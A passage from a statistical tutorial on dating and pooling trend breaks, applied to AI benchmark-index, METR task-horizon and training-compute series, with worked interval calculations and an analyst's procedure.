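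The analyst can also check each series' date against the date estimated from the other series. For a jump, this means computing the series' likelihood ratio at that date and comparing it with 7.35. In the toy example, the first series alone gives observation 6, where the second series has a ratio of 5.1, so the test does not reject a shared date. The second series alone gives observation 4, where the first has a ratio of 7.5, so the test rejects. The results conflict because the cut-off assumes that the other series' date is known, and one short series does not estimate its date precisely enough. The check needs a panel in which the remaining series give a precise date.

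Dropping the series that disagree and pooling the rest makes the interval too narrow. Dropping the earliest and latest of the six bends leaves months 30, 31, 33 and 34. The estimated spread falls to zero, and the interval is month 32 ± 2.0, even though two of the six series gave dates outside it.

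## AI compute, benchmark and task-horizon series: the data and the reported breaks

In most examples so far, every series has one reading a month or a quarter. AI data arrive irregularly because each reading comes from a newly released model. Analysts usually keep only the models that beat every earlier one, and call this running record the frontier.

Three kinds of time series go back far enough for us to estimate when AI progress changed pace. They track models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), the length of the tasks models can complete, and the computing power companies use to train models.

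### The benchmark index

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale. The index estimates one underlying ability for each model from its scores. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses data on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Only five of the records came before 2024. Three of these fell within eight weeks in the winter of 2021–22, and the other two, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, came a year apart. From February 2024, there was a new record about every eight weeks.

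The records have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points around Epoch's fitted trend, equivalent to two and a half months of growth at the recent rate. The scores vary a lot in precision. Epoch's interval for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133, while the one for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, runs from 140 to 144. Few benchmarks cover the early models, so the scores before any break in 2024 are the scarcest and least certain.

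### Task horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long human experts take to complete each of its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length, and the model's 50% task horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Horizons grow roughly exponentially, so analysts work with their logarithms.

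METR used its original suite of tasks to estimate time horizons for 33 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Five of the models predate 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the models, 11 of which had set records.

The interval around a single model's time horizon is wide, often a factor of two in each direction. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file in October 2026 put Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet was released 15 months later and was clearly more capable. One of METR's main researchers thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026).

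The eleven records from June 2024 to November 2025 in the original suite nevertheless lie close to a straight line on a log scale, with a scatter of only about 18%. The intervals are much wider because they describe what would happen if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, whereas in practice all the models attempt much the same ones. If METR misjudges the length of its eight-hour tasks, that error alone distorts the horizon of every model strong enough to attempt them and bends the trend there.

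### Training compute

Epoch measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer carries out to train a model. The estimate is simple if a developer publishes enough detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) active at a time. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch adds a little for later training.

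Most leading companies publish much less. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵, and its estimate for GPT-5 could be wrong by a factor of three either way. Epoch's table of METR's 33 models gives a compute figure for only 15 of them. Of the eleven models that set horizon records from June 2024 onwards, seven have no figure. For five other models, Epoch's notes give a compute estimate inferred from benchmark scores. An analyst cannot pool those estimates with the benchmark index as separate evidence, because a bend in the scores would also produce a bend in the estimates.

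The models also differ far more in compute than in capability. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out within four weeks of each other in 2025, and Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute. Dropping the smaller models to reduce this scatter leaves very few data points.

| Series | Models before 2024 | Models from 2024 | Scatter | Uncertainty of one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
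| Epoch index, records to December 2025 | 5 | 12 | 3.3 points | Interval 4 to 33 points wide |
| METR horizons, original suite | 5 | 28 | About 18%, for records since June 2024 | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Compute estimates for the same METR models | 3 | 12 | Up to a factor of 100 between contemporaries | A factor of 2 to 3 either way for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |

### A break that Epoch estimated from the data

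Epoch fitted two joined trend lines to the 17 index records by least squares, testing 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

Epoch's 90% bootstrap interval for the break date spans 17 months, from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. It extends 13 months before the estimate but only four months after, because GPT-4 is the only record between March 2022 and February 2024. The faster growth could have started at almost any point in that gap.

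Epoch also compared the bent trend with a straight line using the Bayesian and Akaike information criteria, and both favoured the bend. The bend won in about 90% of bootstrap samples on the Akaike criterion and about 80% on the Bayesian one. This is fairly good evidence that growth was not constant, but it doesn't show whether the growth rate changed on a single date. Epoch AI cautions in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a single-break method may not suit real accelerations, which might be more continuous.

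The slope before the break averages two very different rates. The record rose by almost 15 points between December 2021 and March 2022, then by 8 over the next two years. Epoch reports that its conclusions do not change substantially without the models from before 2023, but excluding them leaves GPT-4 as the only record before 2024.

Epoch fitted the same kind of trend to METR's task horizons and found a bend in October 2024, after which growth was 40% faster. Epoch gives no interval for that date. October 2024 falls outside the index's interval, but the horizon series has as few early models as the index, so its interval is probably wide too.

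### A date set by the type of model

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether these models explain the acceleration. It covered four measures: the index, METR's horizons, a combined score on mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves to the early data and checked how well each predicted the results of models released in the next six months.

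On every measure except WeirdML, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not estimate the growth rate precisely.

In a later analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the index rose by 6 points a year for ten record-setting non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year for 13 record-setting reasoning models. The scatter around the two lines is about 2.0 and 1.2 points, respectively. Epoch sorted the models by type before fitting the lines, so September 2024 is the date when reasoning models first appeared. Nobody estimated this date as a break, so it has no confidence interval.

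A break in September 2024 may explain Epoch's April estimate. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models is 4.7 points above the other line and steeper by 7.8 points a year. When a jump and a steeper slope occur together, fitting a trend whose two segments must meet dates the break too early, here by about seven months (4.7/7.8 of a year). A break in September 2024 would therefore appear at around February 2024, fairly close to Epoch's estimate.

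But the non-reasoning models may have sped up on their own before September. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which was released in February 2024. It rose by 11 points in the next twelve months, not much slower than the reasoning models. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so measurement error may explain part of the flat year. If the flat year is real, the trend changed in early 2024, before any reasoning model was on sale.

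### Windows that analysts chose

METR reports how long the horizon takes to double over three periods. The brackets give its confidence intervals where it published them.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, 1.1 suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days [162–223] | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days [129–211] | 131 days [107–161] |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR chose the starting years and did not estimate a break. Doubling times would shorten as the window starts later whether growth changed pace once, in 2023 or 2024, or accelerated smoothly from 2019. The choice of window also matters a lot when there are few models. In the original suite, a line through the records from June 2024 onwards gives a doubling time of about 140 days, while METR's window, which starts five months earlier, gives 109 days. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first suggestion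 that growth had sped up in 2024 was based on six data points.

Doubling times estimated over the longer windows have changed little as later models have been added. Poleg uses METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026 and estimates doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from public and internal benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two of Anthropic's calculations from the spring of 2026. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.86) if the break is at the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.28) if it is at the release of Opus 4.6 less than three months later. The larger increase depends mostly on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6 two months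 later.

METR then spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found growth on Anthropic's index since October 2025 to be 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty about the size of the speed-up but not about its date. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look like an acceleration.

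Whether the data contain a break may depend on which models the analyst includes. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that pattern. In Epoch's public index, the reasoning models stay close to a straight line until June 2026.

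| Series | Reported change in growth | Date | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | From 8.3 to 15.5 points a year | 8 April 2024 (90% interval March 2023 to August 2024) | Estimated by Epoch |
| METR horizons, original suite | 40% faster | October 2024, no interval | Estimated by Epoch |
| Epoch index | From 6 to 14 points a year | September 2024 | First reasoning models |
| METR horizons, 1.1 suite | Doubling time of 131 days since 2023, 89 since 2024 | Start of 2023 and of 2024 | Windows chosen by METR |
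| Anthropic's index | 1.86 times as fast | November 2025 | Release of Opus 4.5 |
| Anthropic's index | 4.28 times as fast | February 2026 | Release of Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9 times as fast | October 2025 | End of METR's comparison period |

Only the two dates that Epoch estimated can be used in break-date comparisons like those in the previous section, and one of them has no published interval.

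### Revisions and ceilings

Revisions change the past values of these series. METR's move to its 1.1 suite lowered its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend since 2023 steeper, even though the models themselves did not change.

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes other choices that matter most for the newest models. Excluding the publicly available tasks cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. Other reasonable curves lower recent horizons by up to 35%, and correcting for noise in the estimated task lengths might lower them by about 30%. These corrections mostly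 lower the end of the series, so they would make an apparent acceleration smaller.

The suite also has few tasks left that are difficult for the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated". The log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that in May METR added Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The same page listed three recent models without time horizons, including GPT-5.5. Any slowdown or acceleration since the spring of 2026 would therefore be hard to see in this series.

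On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. The series needed longer tasks, but if the new horizons are joined to the old ones, the change of tasks in 2026 could look like a change in AI.

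Epoch AI recalculates its whole index as it adds benchmarks, including seven described in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Most scores move by about a point, which is enough to change which models set records. GPT-5.2 scored below Gemini 3 Pro in the earlier data but slightly above it in the September 2026 data.

The earlier data list Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024, the first large gain after the estimated break. The later data list two versions of the model, at 127.2 in May and 132.7 in September, so the earlier score probably belongs to the September version. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, replaces the May Gemini entry among the 17 records, the best estimate of the break moves about five weeks later, to mid-May. That shift is small compared with a 17-month interval, but it comes from correcting the date of a single model.

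### Reasons to expect a shared date

A change in how companies train models should appear in several capability series at once, because the series measure the same models. Four of the eight records on Epoch's index between June 2024 and the end of 2025 came on the same day as a record in METR's time horizon. Epoch notes that within the same few months of 2024, companies made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and models began to produce reasoning steps and use more computing power when answering.

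The shared releases also make the two series' errors dependent. If a company delays a strong model by three months, both series look flat for three months and then jump together, which would resemble a common break without being one.

The shared cause may also apply to a narrower range of tasks than it appears to. The three measures on which progress sped up in Epoch's tests mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The trend on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, stayed straight, but its single year of data from before reasoning models is too little to rule out a break. In METR's November tests, models designed evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research work inside OpenAI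 grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. A series built from research tasks like these might break later than the benchmarks, or not at all.

*General capability* points out that the distance between two scores on Epoch's index depends on modelling assumptions, so a gain of 5 points near 120 need not equal a gain of 5 points near 150. Stretching the scale would not move a sharp bend, but it can turn a straight trend into a curve, and a search for a single bend will return a date even for a curve. METR's horizons have a more natural unit, but the longest ones depend on METR's estimates of how long people would take. If both series curve upwards without a sharp bend, they have no common break date.

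### Reasons to expect compute to lead

Companies pay for compute before a model exists. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 took 55 days, and testing and release come after that. If a faster build-up of compute caused capabilities to accelerate, the bend in compute should come at least a few months before the bend in capabilities. Epoch's table lists each model's compute under its release date, so an analyst would miss most of that lead without re-dating compute to when the training took place.

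The break in capabilities could also come before the break in total training compute. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth of horizons to a rapid increase in compute for reinforcement learning, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that kind of training takes up a sizeable part of the compute budget. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of the compute used for initial training, total training compute rises by only 9%. If it grows from 10% to 100%, the total rises by 82%. Capabilities could therefore start growing faster during the first increase, while the total shows no visible break until the second. The total also excludes the compute a model uses while answering questions.

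Epoch did not test compute for a break in its reports on the acceleration. The closest evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, for which METR had access to internal compute data. METR was confident that faster compute growth did not cause the speed-up since October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of it, with much uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If METR is right about compute, Anthropic's compute series would have no break at that date, and pooling it with the benchmark scores would add noise without helping to date the change.

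## How much precision pooling would add for AI series

Epoch AI dates the change of pace to April 2024 in its benchmark index and to October 2024 in METR's task horizons. If the two series changed pace at the same time, pooling them would narrow the interval for the shared date. The gain depends on how sharply each series changed pace, how much its models scatter around the trend, how many models there are on each side of the break, and how strongly the two series' errors are correlated.

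### The inputs

The table compares a convenient baseline with values from the published data to December 2025. The horizon figures in the last column come from a joined trend with a bend in mid-October 2024, fitted to the 15 record horizons in Epoch's table (one per release day).

| Input | Baseline | Origin of the baseline | Published data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in horizon slope, doublings a year | 2.4 | Difference between METR's windows | 0.8 |
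| Scatter of horizons, doublings | 0.5 | Assumed | 0.32 |
| Change in index slope, points a year | 7 | Measured by Epoch | 7.1 |
| Scatter of the index, points | 2 | Assumed | 3.3 |
| Models before and after the break | 15 and 15 | Assumed | 6 and 9 (horizons), 6 and 11 (index) |
| Correlation between the errors | 0 or 0.5 | Assumed | Unclear |

The slope change assumed for the horizon series is the most generous of these assumptions. It is the difference between METR's rate for 2019 to 2025 (1.7 doublings a year) and its rate from 2024 (4.1), but the two periods overlap and the rates use different task suites. The joined trend rises by 1.8 doublings a year before the bend and 2.6 after it, close to the 40% speed-up that Epoch reported.

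The assumed scatter of 0.5 doubling has some support. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) quotes METR's R² of 0.98 for a straight line through the logarithms of its record horizons, so the line leaves 2% of their variance unexplained. The 15 records have a standard deviation of 3.5 doublings, which puts the scatter around the line at √0.02 × 3.5, or about 0.5 doubling. A bent line fits better, so the scatter around it is smaller.

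### The baseline, step by step

1. For horizons, the scatter divided by the slope change is 0.5/2.4 of a year, or 2.5 months. With 15 models on each side, the bend formula gives a standard error of 2 × 2.5 × √(1/15 + 1/15) = 1.83 months, and a 95% interval of ± 3.6 months.
2. For the index, the same ratio is 2/7 of a year, or 3.4 months. The standard error is 2.50 months and the interval ± 4.9 months.
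3. If the errors are independent, the precisions add up: 1/1.83² + 1/2.50² = 0.46. The pooled standard error is 1/√0.46 = 1.48 months, and the interval is ± 2.9 months.
4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the index adds much less. Its slope changes by 3.5 standard deviations a year and the horizon slope by 4.8, so the index bends 0.73 times as sharply. The correlation formula then makes the pair worth 1.07 times the horizons alone, and the interval is ± 3.5 months.

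With independent errors, adding the index improves precision as much as adding eight more horizon models on each side of the break. With a correlation of 0.5, it improves precision as much as adding one more model on each side, and it shortens each side of the interval by about four days. At a correlation of 0.73 it adds no precision, because the index then bends by exactly as much as a shared shock would make it bend.

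### What the published data give

The published series are much less precise than the baseline. The bend formula assumes evenly spaced readings, so for irregular release dates the term 4/n on each side of the break has to be replaced by

1/n + D²/S,

where D is the time from the break to the average release date on that side, and S is the sum of squared deviations of the release dates from that average. The standard error is then the scatter divided by the slope change, times the square root of the two terms added together.

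For Epoch's index, the terms are 0.86 before the break and 0.29 after it. The standard error is 5.9 months, which gives a 95% interval of ± 11.5 months. The 90% interval is 19 months long, compared with 17 months from Epoch's bootstrap, so the formula works fairly well even with 17 models.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the early models. The six models released before the break account for 111 of the 138 total squared residuals around Epoch's trend, so the assumed scatter of 2 points fits the recent models fairly well but is too small for the early ones. If the scatter was about 5 points before the break and 2 after it, the interval would be roughly ± 16 months.

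For horizons, the same method gives ± 8.4 months. Pooling the two series gives ± 6.8 months if their errors are independent and ± 8.1 months if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Weighting each series by its precision, and taking October 2024 to mean the middle of the month, gives a pooled date of mid-August 2024. With independent errors, the interval runs from January 2024 to early March 2025.

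Even this is a little optimistic. With so few models, the multiplier for a 95% interval should be about 2.2 instead of 1.96, which lengthens the intervals by 10% to 12%. The slope changes are also uncertain, since each is about three standard errors from zero even if the break date is known. If the index slope really changed by one standard error less, or 4.8 points a year, its interval would be 50% longer.

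### Varying the assumptions

Each row of the next table changes one thing in the baseline, except the last row, which uses the published data throughout. All entries are 95% intervals in months.

| Assumption | Horizons alone | With the index, independent errors | With the index, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ± 3.6 | ± 2.9 | ± 3.5 |
| 25 models before, 5 after | ± 4.8 | ± 3.9 | ± 4.6 |
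| 6 models before, 11 after | ± 5.0 | ± 4.0 | ± 4.8 |
| Half the change in horizon slope | ± 7.2 | ± 4.0 | ± 4.8 |
| Index scatter of 3.3 points | ± 3.6 | ± 3.3 | ± 3.6 |
| Twice the scatter in both series | ± 7.2 | ± 5.8 | ± 6.9 |
| Half of each error carries over to the next model | ± 6.2 | ± 5.0 | ± 6.0 |
| Random-walk errors | ± 34 | ± 22 | ± 32 |
| Published data | ± 8.4 | ± 6.8 | ± 8.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second series adds little precision unless the first is weak. If the horizon slope changed by only 1.2 doublings a year, the index would be the better series, and most of the improvement in that row comes from switching to the index rather than from pooling.

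The row with 25 models before the break and 5 after it applies to an analyst dating a very recent change. A break in 2024 has the opposite problem, because few models predate it. With six models before the break and the baseline's other values, the horizon interval would be ± 4.0 months even with unlimited later models. The number of earlier models cannot grow much, because developers have withdrawn some of them and METR could not re-estimate those on its larger task suite.

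The random-walk row assumes that each new model brings a lasting shock of half a doubling and that models arrive two months apart. The slope then changes by 0.4 doubling per model, the signal ratio is 0.64, and the interval is ± 17 models, or 34 months. The baseline has only 30 months of data on each side of the break, so the interval covers the whole record.

Some of the error probably accumulates, because a training method that lifts one model above the trend usually lifts its successors too. There are too few residuals to be sure. The correlation between consecutive residuals is −0.2 for horizons, which suggests independent errors, and 0.2 for the index. The index figure is weaker evidence of independence, because a random walk of 17 points could easily give a value that low once a bent trend is fitted to it.

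The horizon scale is also uneven in the months that matter most. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so a horizon can rise from 3 minutes to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

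Five of the 15 record models have horizons in that band, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every candidate break date from April to October 2024 falls in that period. For some models in the band, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates lie outside METR's 95% interval, which implies a shift of about one doubling, twice the baseline scatter.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimate each model's underlying ability directly. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). An analyst dating a change in capability can therefore use METR's published figures as a scale of ability, but not as literal task lengths.

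### How related the errors are

Epoch AI found that its index predicts the logarithm of the task horizon with an R² of 0.85. Both series trend upwards, which is enough to produce a high R² even if their errors aren't strongly correlated. The precision gained from pooling depends on how correlated their deviations from trend are.

Eleven of the models that set horizon records also have an index score in Epoch's table. Their deviations from the two bent trends have a correlation of about 0.4, which falls to 0.1 without GPT-4, a model far above both trends. Eleven models are too few to distinguish independent errors from errors with a correlation of 0.5.

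METR's change of testing software gives a rough upper limit on the correlation between the scatter in its horizons and the scatter in Epoch's index. METR ran five models on the same tasks in its old and new systems, and each model's two horizons typically differed by 0.36 doubling. GPT-4o's, for example, went from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. If the two runs are equally noisy, each has an error of about 0.25 doubling, which accounts for more than half the variance of the scatter around the horizon trend. Epoch's index does not share that noise, so the correlation can hardly exceed about 0.6. A correlation of 0.5 would require the two series to share nearly all their remaining scatter, and 0.3 seems at least as likely. At 0.3, the pooled baseline interval is ± 3.3 months.

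### What compute adds

If training compute kept growing at the same rate when capabilities sped up, as METR concluded for Anthropic's more recent acceleration, then the compute series has no break of its own and can help only as a control. A model may be above the capability trend because it was trained on an unusually large amount of compute for its time, and subtracting this part of the error makes the break in capabilities easier to see.

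| Correlation between compute and horizon errors | Horizon interval with compute as a control, in months |
|---|---|
| 0 | ± 3.6 |
| 0.3 | ± 3.4 |
| 0.5 | ± 3.1 |
| 0.7 | ± 2.6 |

These figures need a compute estimate for every model in the horizon series, and few are available. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) merges METR's horizons with Epoch's compute figures and uses the non-Chinese models that have both. In Epoch's table, that rule leaves eight models, three of them from before 2024. Errors in the estimates weaken the control further. If half the variance in compute around its trend is estimation error, a true correlation of 0.5 is measured as 0.35, and the interval widens from ± 3.1 to ± 3.4 months.

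If compute did bend on the same date, and as sharply relative to its scatter as horizons do in the baseline, three independent series with 15 models on each side of the break would give an interval of ± 2.2 months. With only three compute estimates before the break and five after it, the interval would be ± 2.7 months, compared with ± 2.9 without compute. It would be better to improve the estimates for the old models before adding compute to the pool.

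### April or September 2024?

Epoch's estimated break, 8 April 2024, comes 5.2 months before the release of o1-preview on 12 September. The table shows how often the 95% interval would exclude one of these dates if the true break was on the other.

| Data | Horizons alone | With the index, independent errors | With the index, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 81% | 94% | 83% |
| 25 models before, 5 after | 56% | 74% | 59% |
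| Published data | 22% | 32% | 24% |

The baseline could separate April from September reasonably well even without pooling, but the published data could not. Excluding the wrong date in 80% of samples requires a standard error of about 1.8 months. Pooling the published series gives 3.5 months at best, so the data would need to contain about three and a half times as much information. The interval from January 2024 to March 2025 contains both dates.

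Pooling could also narrow the interval around the wrong date. Because of the 4.7-point jump to reasoning models in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, fitting a joined trend would place the break about seven months too early. If horizons jumped in the same proportion, the pooled interval would be centred on February 2024, and at ± 2.9 months it would exclude the true date.

An analyst who allows for the jump loses the bend's long-run precision but can use the jump to date the break. With a scatter of 2 points, a jump of 4.7 points has a signal ratio of 5.5, which gives an interval of ± 2 models, or about four months. Record-setting models alone cannot shorten the interval much, because none came out in the twelve weeks between Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and o1-mini, which was released with o1-preview. The index would be the same wherever in those twelve weeks the jump occurred.

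### If one series lags the other

If the index bent 3 or 6 months before or after horizons, the pooled date lies between the two break dates. It is nearer to the horizon date because horizons get more weight, 65% in the baseline with independent errors and 79% with a correlation of 0.5. The table shows how often the pooled interval contains each true date.

| Lag, in months | Error correlation | Pooled interval, in months | Coverage of the horizon date | Coverage of the index date |
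|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ± 2.9 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 0 | ± 2.9 | 89% | 74% |
| 6 | 0 | ± 2.9 | 71% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.5 | ± 3.5 | 94% | 73% |
| 6 | 0.5 | ± 3.5 | 89% | 23% |

Estimated separately, the horizon date has an interval of ± 3.6 months and the index date one of ± 4.9 months, and each interval contains its own date in 95% of samples. With independent errors and a three-month lag, pooling shortens the horizon interval by 0.7 months on each side and lowers its coverage by 6 percentage points. It shortens the index interval by 2 months on each side and lowers its coverage by 21 points. With a six-month lag, the pooled interval is useless for the index date. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, pooling barely changes the horizon interval and makes the index estimate worse.

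Coverage aside, pooling can still bring the estimate closer to the truth on average, because it may reduce noise by more than enough to offset a small bias. The bias and the noise reduction cancel when the lag equals the standard error of the difference between the two estimated dates. That standard error is √(1.83² + 2.50²), or 3.1 months, in the baseline and 2.2 months with a correlation of 0.5. A test for a shared date would detect a lag of that size in only 17% of samples, so an analyst will seldom be able to tell from the data whether pooling has helped or hurt.

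The published series have a longer break-even lag, 7.3 months, because they are so noisy. Epoch's two dates are about 6.2 months apart, which is less than one standard error. If the true lag were three months and the errors independent, the pooled interval of ± 6.8 months would contain the horizon date in 94% of samples and the index date in 91%. With a six-month lag, these figures would be 91% and 80%.

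### A procedure for an analyst

1. **Count models, not days.** Epoch AI compared growth curves on several versions of its data, including two with one value for every day. That is reasonable for comparing forecasts. But putting the 1,441 days between the first and last index records into the bend formula, instead of the 17 models, would shrink the interval from ± 11.5 months to little more than ± 1 without adding any information.

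2. **Test each series for a break before pooling.** In Epoch's simulations of its index method, the search reported an acceleration in 38% of artificial series that had none. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement in experimental research, shows a sensible way to handle a doubtful break. It tries every release date that leaves at least three models on each side. One of its two measures had a significant break in December 2025. The other had its best candidate on the same day, but with a bootstrap p-value of 0.12, and for that measure *TasteVal* kept a single trend.

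3. **Choose between a bend and a jump.** Fit both, and compare the dates. If they differ by more than a few months, report both.

4. **Pool series that measure capability separately.** The index and METR's horizons qualify, as long as all the horizons come from one task suite. Compute belongs in the pool only if it has a break of its own and the analyst has re-dated it from release to training. Otherwise it can serve as a control for the models with independent estimates. Compute figures inferred from benchmark scores should stay out.

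5. **Estimate the correlation between the errors, and give the interval for more than one value.** With ten or so shared models the estimate will be poor. An interval for independent errors and one for a correlation of 0.5 show the reader the range.

6. **Report the gap between the separate dates with its own interval.** A test of a shared date can accompany it, such as the one by Kim and colleagues for bends or by Oka and Perron for jumps, but with fewer than 20 models a failure to reject says little. For the published series, the gap is 6 months ± 14.

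Along with the pooled date, the analyst should report each series' own date and interval, the number of models on each side of the break, and the assumption about how errors persist. It also helps to refit with each model left out in turn, particularly GPT-4, and report how far the pooled date moves.

Separate dates are better when the test rejects a shared date, when there is a known reason for a lag longer than the break-even value, when the question concerns one series in particular, or when pooling shortens the best single interval by less than about a tenth. The last condition holds for the index and horizons if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The pooled interval is then ± 8.1 months, compared with ± 8.4 for horizons alone, and a gain of 0.3 months does not justify assuming that the two series changed pace together.
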